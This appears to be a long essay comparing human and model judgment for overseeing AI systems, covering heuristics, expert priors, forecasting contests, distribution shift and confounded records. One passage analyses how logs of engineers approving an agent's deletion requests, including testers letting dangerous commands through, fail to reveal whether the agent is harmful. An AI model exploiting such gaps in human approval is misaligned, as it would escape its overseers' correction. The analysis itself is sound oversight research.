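Gigerenzer and Brighton go further and defend rules that ignore most of the facts. One of them, "take-the-best", decides which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks the most reliable clue first, perhaps whether each city has a football team in the top league. If only one city does, it picks that city and stops. Otherwise, it goes on to the next clue. On 20 data sets, covering subjects such as dropout rates in Chicago schools, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately on average than both equal weights and a fitted regression. It used an average of 2.4 clues, while the other two used 7.7. Equal weights also beat the regression. That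 removed a doubt about the earlier evidence, in which researchers had tested only the regression on fresh cases.

These wins depend on the conditions. According to research cited by Gigerenzer and Brighton, equal weights do well when the clues together explain at most half the variation in outcomes, there are ten or fewer cases per clue, and the clues overlap. Take-the-best can fail even when it has no bias. In one artificial test with unrelated clues, it lost to a more elaborate version that accounted for dependence between clues.

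In these tests a computer applied the rules the same way every time, so the results are not evidence for human intuition, although the subtitle of *Homo Heuristicus*, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", suggests that they are. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, Shalizi considers the possibility that expert judgment is itself a quick heuristic, about as accurate as a brain can manage with limited time and information. If so, the company could write the heuristic down and have software apply it.

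When a complex model has too few cases, the best replacement may be a checklist rather than a person. A respiratory therapist could probably write a decent one for answers about oxygen machines in an afternoon. It would reject any answer that recommends an aerosol or a flammable solvent without a warning, and any answer that leaves out ventilation.

### Expert knowledge as imaginary cases

Statisticians have a convenient way to say how much an expert's knowledge is worth. They treat it as a prior, an estimate that somebody holds before looking at the data, and measure its strength in imaginary cases. Suppose a therapist expects a share *g* of the model's oxygen answers to be wrong, and is as confident as if they had already checked *m* answers. Staff then check *n* real answers and find *k* wrong. The combined estimate of the error rate is

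(*m* · *g* + *k*)/(*m* + *n*).

If *g* is 10%, *m* is 40, and all twelve real answers are correct, the estimate is 4/52, or about 8%. The twelve answers alone would give an estimate of 0%, which is implausibly low.

A prior lowers the variance of an estimate because its imaginary cases stay the same from sample to sample, but it adds bias if the expert is wrong. The next table gives the estimate's typical error, in percentage points, after twelve real checks by a company whose expert expects 10%.

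| True error rate | No prior | Prior worth 10 cases | Prior worth 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 13.2 | 11.6 | 15.7 |

When the expert is right, a confident prior is worth a great deal. When the true rate is three times what the expert expected, the confident prior does more harm than good. The weaker prior still helps a little, even though it is just as wrong, because twelve cases are such poor evidence that a mild pull in the wrong direction costs less than the variance it removes. In general, with a true rate *t*, the prior improves the estimate as long as

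(*g* − *t*)² < *t*(1 − *t*) · (1/*n* + 2/*m*).

Real cases eventually outweigh a mistaken prior. If the company checked 400 answers and found 120 wrong, the confident expert's estimate would rise to 28%. But a company with sparse data may wait a long time for 400 cases, and the expert's mistake can determine many verdicts in the meantime.

Very good forecasters can have bad priors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Expecting gradual change may work well for most political questions but poorly for AI progress.

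Experts also find it hard to say what *m* is. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) offers a method that doesn't require them to. In its example, a retail chain wants to improve the range of products in one shop but has seen too few past ranges there to estimate what customers prefer. The shop's manager chose those ranges after years of talking to customers, so the chain believes that the best of them, which earned $21 per customer, can't be far below the best possible. That belief may be false, for instance if the manager was trying to increase market share instead of revenue.

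Sturt starts with every account of customer preferences that fits the sales data. Some of these accounts imply that a perfect range would earn far more than $21. Sturt sets a ceiling on what a perfect range could earn, removes the accounts that imply more, and works out the least each new range could earn under the rest. Repeating this for each possible ceiling gives a curve for each range, which shows its guaranteed revenue if the manager was nearly right, somewhat wrong or badly wrong. The chain can then choose a range that does well if the manager's belief is true and loses little if it isn't. Sturt has tried this only on a stylised shop and on route planning, so how much it would earn a real chain is unknown. The approach still suits oversight, because a reviewer can often say that an answer is unlikely to be far wrong without being able to give a number.

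### When to trust the person's extra knowledge

*Prediction Machines* assigns cases with sparse data to people. The argument holds only if the model has no information beyond the few recorded cases and the person has additional, sound knowledge.

People often do know more. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers questioned them about particular babies and drew out a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor reasoning from adult patients would have misread them.

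Kahneman and Klein's article examines whether such knowledge is sound. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts who got things right, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

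Fire commanders and the nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

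The same person can meet the conditions for one task and fail them for another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be skilled at judging accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. An expert's confidence does not show where the skill ends, because an unfounded hunch can feel the same as one based on long experience. People also tend to feel sure when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak.

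These conditions cast doubt on the claim that people do better when data are sparse. If outcomes are rare everywhere, the person has had no more chance to learn from them than the model has. A customer-service employee who has seen the company's twelve checked answers has only those cases to learn from and no special skill at interpreting them. The therapist, however, may have spent twenty years visiting patients at home and hearing about accidents, and so knows of many more outcomes than the company has on file. The human advantage with sparse data therefore belongs to people with relevant experience from elsewhere, and a company that sends rare questions to whichever reviewer is free will not get it.

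Recognising a face after one meeting works in the same way. The person has seen that face only once, but has learned from many thousands of other faces which differences matter.

Kahneman and Klein do not claim that a person who passes their test will beat a formula. They say a formula needs a trustworthy list of facts, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the expense, and conditions that will not change soon. When data are sparse, the body of similar cases is missing. In 2009 that often left a skilled expert as the best option, because a formula had nothing else to draw on.

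### What a pretrained model brings to a small sample

Unlike a regression in 1979, which learned everything from its data table, a language model starts with what it learned in training and can adapt its answers to a few worked examples in the prompt without further training. If the company gives its AI judge the twelve checked oxygen answers, they only need to show how strict the staff are, because the judge has already learned in training that oxygen makes things burn fiercely. Twelve examples may be enough for that much smaller task.

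The drawback of putting cases in the prompt is that they can't also serve as a fair test. The company could show the judge eleven answers, test it on the twelfth, and repeat this until it has tested the judge on all twelve. Twelve results might be enough to identify a very poor judge, but not to tell which of two good judges is better.

Researchers have also built pretrained models for tables of numbers. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the latest, which the company trained entirely on artificial tables. To make each table, the company's software draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and picks some of the resulting quantities as inputs and one as the outcome to predict. Training on an enormous variety of these tables in effect gives the model a prior about the kinds of pattern that tables contain. Given a real table, the model predicts the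 missing outcomes without fitting its weights to that table.

On a public benchmark of 51 data sets, TabPFN-3 beat tuned versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost in more than 80% of comparisons. These three methods combine many decision trees and were the usual choice for such data. Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3 on six very sparse data sets, mostly biomedical, with 102 to 322 cases and 1,117 to 22,215 features per case. TabPFN-3 had the highest score when it combined 32 runs, each using a different selection of features.

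Prior Labs sells the model and chose those six data sets itself, but other papers mostly agree. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 classification data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 data sets for predicting which borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender then loses. Its relative advantage tended to shrink as the data sets grew, as expected from a useful prior. The pattern is loose, however, and the largest gain in predicting defaults came on a data set with 100,000 rows.

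Results on medical data in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) are more mixed. TabPFN-3 was slightly better than XGBoost and LightGBM at predicting diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but by less than the variation between runs. It did worse than XGBoost on MIMIC and eICU, two collections of intensive care records with enough patients that there is less need for a prior. XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759.

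Gigerenzer and Brighton had warned that general-purpose models tend to predict badly when data are sparse, because they must allow for many possible patterns. TabPFN doesn't refute the mathematics behind that warning, because although it is general-purpose, it has learned to favor some patterns over others, much as take-the-best relies on the first useful clue. These results also show only that TabPFN outperformed other software, not that it would outperform an experienced doctor or even one of Dawes's equal-weight formulas.

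### AI and expert forecasters on one-off events

Forecasting contests compare AI with skilled people on questions with very little outcome data. A particular election or ceasefire negotiation happens only once, so forecasters have no record of earlier runs and must combine general knowledge with the news. If the argument for human judgment is right, people should have the advantage on these questions, and until 2025 they had it.

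Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores on a scale where zero means the two teams did equally well. The bots were 11.3 points behind in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was down to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Chance could easily produce a gap as small as the summer one (*p* = 0.935).

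Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and people did better in the individual rankings. Professionals took the top four places in the summer season, ahead of every bot, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

Other contests support the same conclusion. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models still could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its ForecastBench test, and that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters,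 though the rankings are public. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Most of the leading systems are specialised, and he estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

These human forecasters are much better than the reviewers most companies employ. They have made many forecasts and seen the results, which gives them the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. If AI matches them, it very likely does better than an ordinary employee guessing about something unfamiliar.

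Alexander thinks it is still unclear how far this success extends to other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened. Many oversight questions have this form. A reviewer who blocks a command never learns whether it would have done harm, so neither people nor models get the feedback they would need to become good at such judgments.

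For ordinary questions with sparse outcome data, we can no longer assume that a language model's judgments rest only on the recorded cases. Its other knowledge may still be wrong. For example, it may have learned a common mistake about cleaning products from thousands of web pages, leaving it with a wrong prior that carries as much weight as a great many observed cases would. The company can look for such mistakes by asking the AI judge questions about home oxygen that equipment makers have already answered in their safety leaflets. There may be several hundred of these questions, even though staff have checked only a dozen real answers.

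The therapist is still worth paying, but their time is probably best spent choosing the questions for that test, writing the checklist and correcting the AI judge's instructions where the judge goes wrong, rather than reading each oxygen answer as it comes in. They may also know things that no leaflet contains, for example that patients often leave the oxygen running while they clean. If someone writes this down, the AI judge can use it on every later answer.

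## Novel situations: rare decisive facts and changed populations

The argument that people should judge novel cases covers three situations. An otherwise familiar case may contain a rare fact that the model has no record of. The mix of cases may have changed, or the same signs may now mean something else. Or something may happen that nobody had thought of. In each situation, somebody has to notice that the usual prediction no longer applies and make a better one, but the same party need not do both.

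### A rare fact outside the model

Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a rare fact absent from the model makes its usual prediction wrong.

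Adding a variable for broken legs would not help much. If one professor in 2,000 has a broken leg on a given night, records of 2,000 evenings would contain about one example. Hundreds of other rare facts could also keep someone at home, such as a funeral or a burst pipe. A person doesn't need examples because they understand why someone in a plaster cast stays in.

In Meehl's story the doctor supplies the fact, but anyone who knew it could make the new prediction, so the human advantage is mostly access to information. The equation had no way to use the doctor's remark, whereas a current language model would draw the right conclusion if someone typed it into the prompt. Suppose an answer correctly tells a customer that the company does not take back opened cosmetics, but the manufacturer recalled the customer's face cream this morning. The AI judge can catch the problem if the recall notice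 is in the files it reads, but if the manufacturer only phoned the shop manager, the manager has to catch it. People also see decisive exceptions where there are none, so extra facts don't guarantee that their overrides will succeed.

### Changed populations and changed relations

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the three kinds of distribution shift that statisticians distinguish. Let *x* be the recorded features of a case, *y* the right answer, *p* the distribution of old cases, and *q* the distribution of new ones.

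Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, so *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but the relation between features and right answers stays the same, so *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppose 80% of the company's refund answers concern clothes and 20% concern electronics. If 2% of the clothes answers and 17% of the electronics answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 5%. When electronics rise to 60% of the queue after Christmas, the error rate rises to 11%, although the model is as accurate on each kind of question as before. The effect can be worse when the new cases were rare or missing in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime pictures and has to work at night.

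Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes how common each label is but not what cases with a given label look like (*q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*)). The AI judge that the company tested on 5,000 refund answers flagged 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones, when 5% were wrong. If a faulty update raises the share of wrong answers to 20% and the flagging rates stay the same, the judge passes 200 wrong answers and 3,920 correct ones in every 5,000. The chance that a passed answer is wrong rises from about 1% to 4.9%. If a wrong answer is still twenty times as bad as a delay, that is just enough to justify holding every answer.

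Under concept shift, the distribution of cases stays the same, *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*), but the right answers change, *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppose 500 of every 5,000 answers promise a refund to someone who bought the item between 15 and 30 days ago, and auditors used to find 10 of these 500 wrong. When the company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, all 500 become wrong, even though their wording hasn't changed.

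The direction of cause and effect suggests which shift to expect. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) associates covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from its symptoms is predicting a cause from its effects. An epidemic can bring label shift to this task, because many more patients have flu but flu still causes the same cough.

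Software can detect covariate shift by comparing new cases with old ones, without knowing the right answers. Label shift shows up indirectly. In the example, the share of answers that the judge flags would jump from 6% to 18%, but a harder mix of questions could cause the same jump, so somebody would have to audit a sample to find the cause. Concept shift can't be detected from the incoming text. Apart from whoever changed the policy, people learn about the change only when they are told or when new audits come in.

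The better prediction may then come from someone else. For the Christmas rush and the faulty update, the company can correct its error rates with arithmetic, and an employee with a feel for the old rates has no advantage. After the policy change, a conventional model would need newly audited answers, while a language model can read the new policy and apply it to the next answer. The manager who shortened the return period should announce the change but probably shouldn't be the one to check 5,000 answers against it.

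### Why confidence can stay high

Often nobody announces a shift, so it would help if software could recognise an unfamiliar case itself. A model's confidence can be a badly misleading signal of unfamiliarity, even though it is the obvious one to use.

Suppose a simple model learned from the company's old payment service that large payments are riskier than small ones. For a payment of *a* dollars, it computes *z* = 4 − *a*/25 and gives the payment a probability of being safe equal to

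1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The model gives a payment close to $0 a 98% probability of being safe, a payment of $100 a 50% probability, and a payment of $200 a 2% probability. The new service records withdrawals from the company's account as negative amounts. For a withdrawal of $200, *z* is 12, and the model gives a 99.9994% probability that the instruction is safe. Nothing in the past data supports that figure. The model's confidence depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the withdrawal lies further on the safe side than any payment in the training data.

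A separate check can measure how familiar a case is. If past payments averaged $80 with a standard deviation of $40, the withdrawal is seven standard deviations below the average, and the company could hold any transaction more than four standard deviations from the average. For text or images, software can turn each case into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the nearest past cases. Another method is to train several models on different samples and hold any case on which they disagree, because models that agree on familiar cases often disagree where they had no data.

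All these checks rely on recorded features, so they can't reveal a broken leg or a new refund policy when those features look normal. Sometimes a much cruder check is enough. A script can count how many of the agent's actions on each payment service someone has reviewed, and the count is zero for the service the company connected yesterday.

### Searching for confident errors in advance

Computer scientists often use "unknown unknown" more narrowly than *Prediction Machines* does, to mean an error that a model makes with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* contrasts these errors with cases where the model is uncertain, which prediction by exception would send to a person.

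Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to look for a model's confident errors. One system they tested rated web pages for hate speech so that advertisers could avoid it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If such a system correctly classifies 95% of the pages of each type, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one piece of hate speech that the system missed.

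Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned almost nothing for submitting a page but up to 50 cents if the system had misclassified it, with the highest payments for the most confident mistakes. In early versions, workers sent in harmless pages that the system had misclassified as hate speech, because those were much easier to find, and some submitted random pages and claimed that the system had misclassified them. The researchers then split the task in two, so that workers searched for each type of error separately.

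In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate speech system. The usual inspection, which samples evenly across confidence levels, found errors in 9% of pages. For a second system, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages the system had passed with 100% confidence. When the researchers trained a new model on some of the errors, it classified the rest fairly well, so the old system had probably missed whole categories of page rather than isolated pages.

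The inspectors could check only the pages sampled for them, while the workers could search the whole web and immediately saw the system's classification of each page. The experiment is therefore better evidence for searching with an incentive than for having people do the searching. *Beat the Machine* did not test whether an AI agent with the same instructions would find as many errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes that software summarise the model's confident predictions as simple rules and that workers try to find an exception to each one. In the company's case, a rule might be that every payment to a known supplier is safe.

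Searching in advance is also the only way to prepare for a specific event nobody has thought of yet, because somebody has to imagine it first. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that machines assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand, while people are much better at thinking of cases missing from it. His team was asking financial analysts to invent kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

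Newer evidence gives less reason to reserve that job for people, because it is no longer safe to assume that only they can imagine what the data leaves out. *AlienBench* (2026) adapts a task that the psychologist Thomas Ward used in 1994, in which people invent creatures from another planet. It counts how many of ten features depart from what is familiar. The creatures from all ten language models departed further than those from the 100 people given the same prompt. A strange idea isn't necessarily useful, though, and a long list of bizarre payment failures might omit the one that eventually happens.

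If an event happens that nobody imagined, a general check for unfamiliar cases may detect it before any person does, but nobody will have a tested way to predict what comes next.

### When an unusual case should go to a person

*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (Hong, Lamberson and Page, 2021) works out when people can still improve on an algorithm. Hong, Lamberson and Page expect people to add less and less in ordinary cases as algorithms get more data. With more data, algorithms become more accurate and also use more of the information that people use, so the two increasingly make the same mistakes.

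In one example, the squared error of the person's predictions averages 6 and the algorithm's averages 3, and their errors tend to go in opposite directions (a covariance of −1). The best weighted average of the two puts 36% of the weight on the person and has about half the algorithm's squared error. If the algorithm's squared error then falls to 1 and the covariance rises to 0.75, the best weight on the person falls to 5%, and the weighted average has only 1% less squared error than the algorithm alone.

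In the remaining cases, which Hong and colleagues call atypical, past data are uninformative, perhaps because of a financial crash or a new law. They write that they "will assume" people predict better here, because people can reason from analogy, imagine other futures and understand causes. These reasons are plausible, but the article doesn't test them.

Even if the assumption is true, somebody has to recognise which cases are atypical, and that is itself a prediction. Let *H* be the share of all cases that are atypical and correctly recognised, and *F* the share that are ordinary but mistaken for atypical. Giving every suspected atypical case to a person reduces the total squared error if

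*H*/*F* > (*Θ* − 1)*c* / ((*Ψ* − 1)*h*).

On ordinary cases, the algorithm's squared error is *c* and the person's is *Θc*. On atypical cases, the person's squared error is *h* and the algorithm's is *Ψh*.

In the article's example, *Θ* = 4, *Ψ* = 10 and *h* is twice as large as *c*. If *c* is 1, each false alarm raises the error by 3, from 1 to 4, and each correctly recognised case lowers it by 18, from 20 to 2. One correctly recognised case therefore offsets six false alarms, so even a crude ability to spot atypical cases is useful.

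This depends heavily on *Ψ*. If the person is only one and a half times as accurate as the algorithm on atypical cases, a good catch gains 1, and the company needs more than three good catches for every false alarm. If the two are equally accurate, handing cases to the person can't improve the predictions.

The article opens with two stories that show how hard recognition can be. In 2017 Google sent a balloon from Puerto Rico to restore internet access in flooded parts of Peru, and its engineers kept overruling the guidance system because it steered off course. They eventually realised it was tacking, or zigzagging to use the wind as sailors do. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots kept raising the plane's nose while software that relied on a single damaged sensor kept lowering it. Both the engineers and the pilots fought for control of a machine that was behaving strangely, but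 only the pilots were right to do so.

### People and current models on unfamiliar tasks

Experiments are needed to measure the size of *Ψ* for current models. The most direct evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human testers had a single attempt at each game and the same information as the AI systems.

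The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent exploring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players and that the formula squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. An AI that solves a level in ten times as many actions as the human standard therefore gets 1%.

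When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people seemed to have an enormous advantage over AI systems. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified AI score at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. OpenAI then found that the official test software had been lowering its model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

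By September the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the surrounding software. This matters for ranking models but less for deciding who should oversee what, because a company always uses a model together with some software. The company does have to test the combination it runs. The scoring also accounted for part of the original gap. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complains that a game counted only if at least two of ten people had solved it, so people were bound to score well.

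In a smaller experiment, both people and AI models did poorly on unfamiliar types of items. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people with several models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task in which learners chose their own goals. On average, people got 64% right on test items like the ones they had learned from and 15% right on items of a new type. Most of the models did worse than people on both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the familiar items and close to the human score on the new ones.

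Other experiments find that people and models generalise differently. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a game in which players see one or more numbers and infer which others belong with them. People generalised from a single example, using both mathematical rules and similarity, while the language models needed more examples and relied more on rules. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also found a clear difference between how people and models handled invented verbs. These tasks don't show who would predict better in a real emergency. But if people and models generalise differently, their mistakes probably differ too, and a less accurate person could then still improve the AI's prediction, by the reasoning of Hong and colleagues.

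### Finding out instead of guessing

The fall from 64% to 15% suggests that people extrapolate badly too. Epidemics offer a more realistic test, and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* summarises several contests between groups of people and computational models. People did better at predicting two US flu seasons but worse at predicting the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya in the Americas, where the virus had only recently begun to spread. If people were especially good with novelty, one would expect the opposite, though two contests are too few to be sure.

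In Germany and Poland, people predicted new Covid cases better than the models did, but predicted deaths worse. *Chimeric forecasting* suggests this is likely because the models used reported cases to predict later deaths, and people may not have.

A defender of human oversight can reply that a person facing something new can halt the process and find out more instead of predicting from what they already know. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's first instruction to the new payment service is harmful. If blocking a harmless instruction is a loss of 1 and approving a harmful one is a loss of 20, the expected loss is 2 for approving and 0.9 for blocking. If the engineer can settle the question by sending one cent through a test account, at a loss of 0.2, testing is better than either. Testing would be the best choice for any true chance of harm between 1% and 80%,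 so the engineer needs only a rough estimate.

This is a good argument for pausing the agent, but a simple program can pause it, and an AI judge with access to the test account could send the cent. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models can be very good at learning by trial and error, at least in games where a wrong move does no damage. People keep an advantage when finding out requires a phone call to someone who trusts them, a look at the physical equipment, or authority that the company has not given to software. Sometimes neither people nor AI systems can wait for more information, as was the case for the 737 Max pilots.

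The company could hold the first twenty instructions to any new payment service until somebody has run a test, which would protect the company without requiring anyone to predict well. An engineer who reads the service's documentation to design that test will also learn that the service records withdrawals as negative amounts.

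## Knowing how the data were produced

The agent has no history on the new payment service, but its deletion requests fill a log with tens of thousands of entries. A model trained on that log would give a very high probability that the next request is fine to approve. But the log records only whether engineers approved each request, not whether it was harmful. Suppose they approve 97% of harmless requests, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve prompts in general, and 86% of harmful ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers let dangerous commands through. They would then have approved 97% of the requests in the log if none were harmful, and 95% if a fifth were. Nobody knows the two approval rates precisely enough to use a gap of two percentage points to tell a harmless agent from a disastrous one.

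*Prediction Machines* uses the term "unknown knowns" for this regime, in which the data are plentiful but misleading. A longer log would reduce the variance of the model's predictions but not their bias, which comes from how people made the records, so the model would only give the wrong answer with higher confidence.

### Hotel prices and queen sacrifices

To put numbers on the book's hotel example, suppose occupancy, in per cent, is 70 − 0.2*P* in winter and 130 − 0.2*P* in summer, where *P* is the price in dollars. In either season, raising the price by $10 lowers occupancy by 2 percentage points. The manager charges $100 in winter and $200 in summer, so the records show 50% occupancy at $100 and 90% at $200. A model given only prices and occupancy will estimate that an extra $10 *raises* occupancy by 4 points. If the manager relies on that estimate and charges $200 in winter, occupancy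 will be 30% instead of the predicted 90%.

The season is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Reverse causation could produce the same pattern. If the manager raised the price whenever bookings came in quickly, occupancy would be driving the price.

The model's prediction is still right for a travel agent who sees the hotel charging $200 tonight and wants to know whether it has rooms left. Statisticians write the travel agent's question as P(occupancy | price = 200) and the manager's as P(occupancy | do(price = 200)), where "do" means that somebody sets the price rather than observing it. The records are good evidence for estimating the first probability but poor evidence for the second.

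The same book warns that a program that learned chess only from grandmasters' games might give its queen away at the first opportunity. Grandmasters who sacrifice their queen usually win, because they do it only when they have already worked out a winning sequence. The strong position causes both the sacrifice and the win. A program that learns by playing against itself would soon stop making bad sacrifices, because it would lose when it tried them.

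### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

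A third system was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, and any doctor on the ward could have explained why. Asthma alarmed the doctors, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The hospitals therefore recorded few deaths among people with asthma, and the software learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Caruana (2017) adds another cause, which is that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

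The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. For simplicity, it assumes that doctors consider only asthma when choosing who goes to intensive care.

| Patients | Sent to intensive care | Would die in intensive care | Would die with ordinary care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 5% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

The recorded death rate for patients with asthma is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, well below the 11.2% for everyone else. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the death rate without intensive care, which is twice as high for patients with asthma as for everyone else.

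Testing the model on new patients, as Meehl's rules for a fair comparison require, would not expose the mistake, because the same hospitals treat new patients in the same way. In 2015, Caruana and his co-authors trained a newer type of model on 9,847 of the earlier patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was the most accurate model they tried on these data, and it too associated asthma with lower risk.

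Whether this is an error depends on what the model is for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers. An insurer, like the travel agent, wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual treatment, whereas a doctor, like the hotel manager, is choosing the treatment.

The researchers in the 1990s knew several ways to remove the asthma error from the neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to find other errors like it. If pregnant women also received extra care, for instance, the networks might have learned to send them home. The project instead used a logistic regression model, which had learned the same thing about asthma but had a weight that somebody could correct by hand.

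Twenty years later, the newer model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Members of the original project had not noticed either pattern, although they were already worried about this kind of mistake. People who know how a hospital works can still miss ways its routines affect the data, and it helps a great deal if they can read what the model has learned.

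Some of the patterns came from record-keeping. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered a zero for any rate they considered normal. Patients with no result for a common blood test had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The records in the asthma case were misleading about what would happen under a different treatment. Sometimes there is no record of the outcome at all. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime only if a judge releases them, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how good a worker is only if it hires them. Computer scientists call these outcomes selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that introduced the term.

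Selective labels can mislead a model when judges act on information that isn't recorded, such as the presence of a family in the courtroom ready to take the defendant home. The released defendants are then safer than jailed defendants with the same written record, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of releasing the others. The missing outcomes for jailed defendants also make it hard to tell how well a model works.

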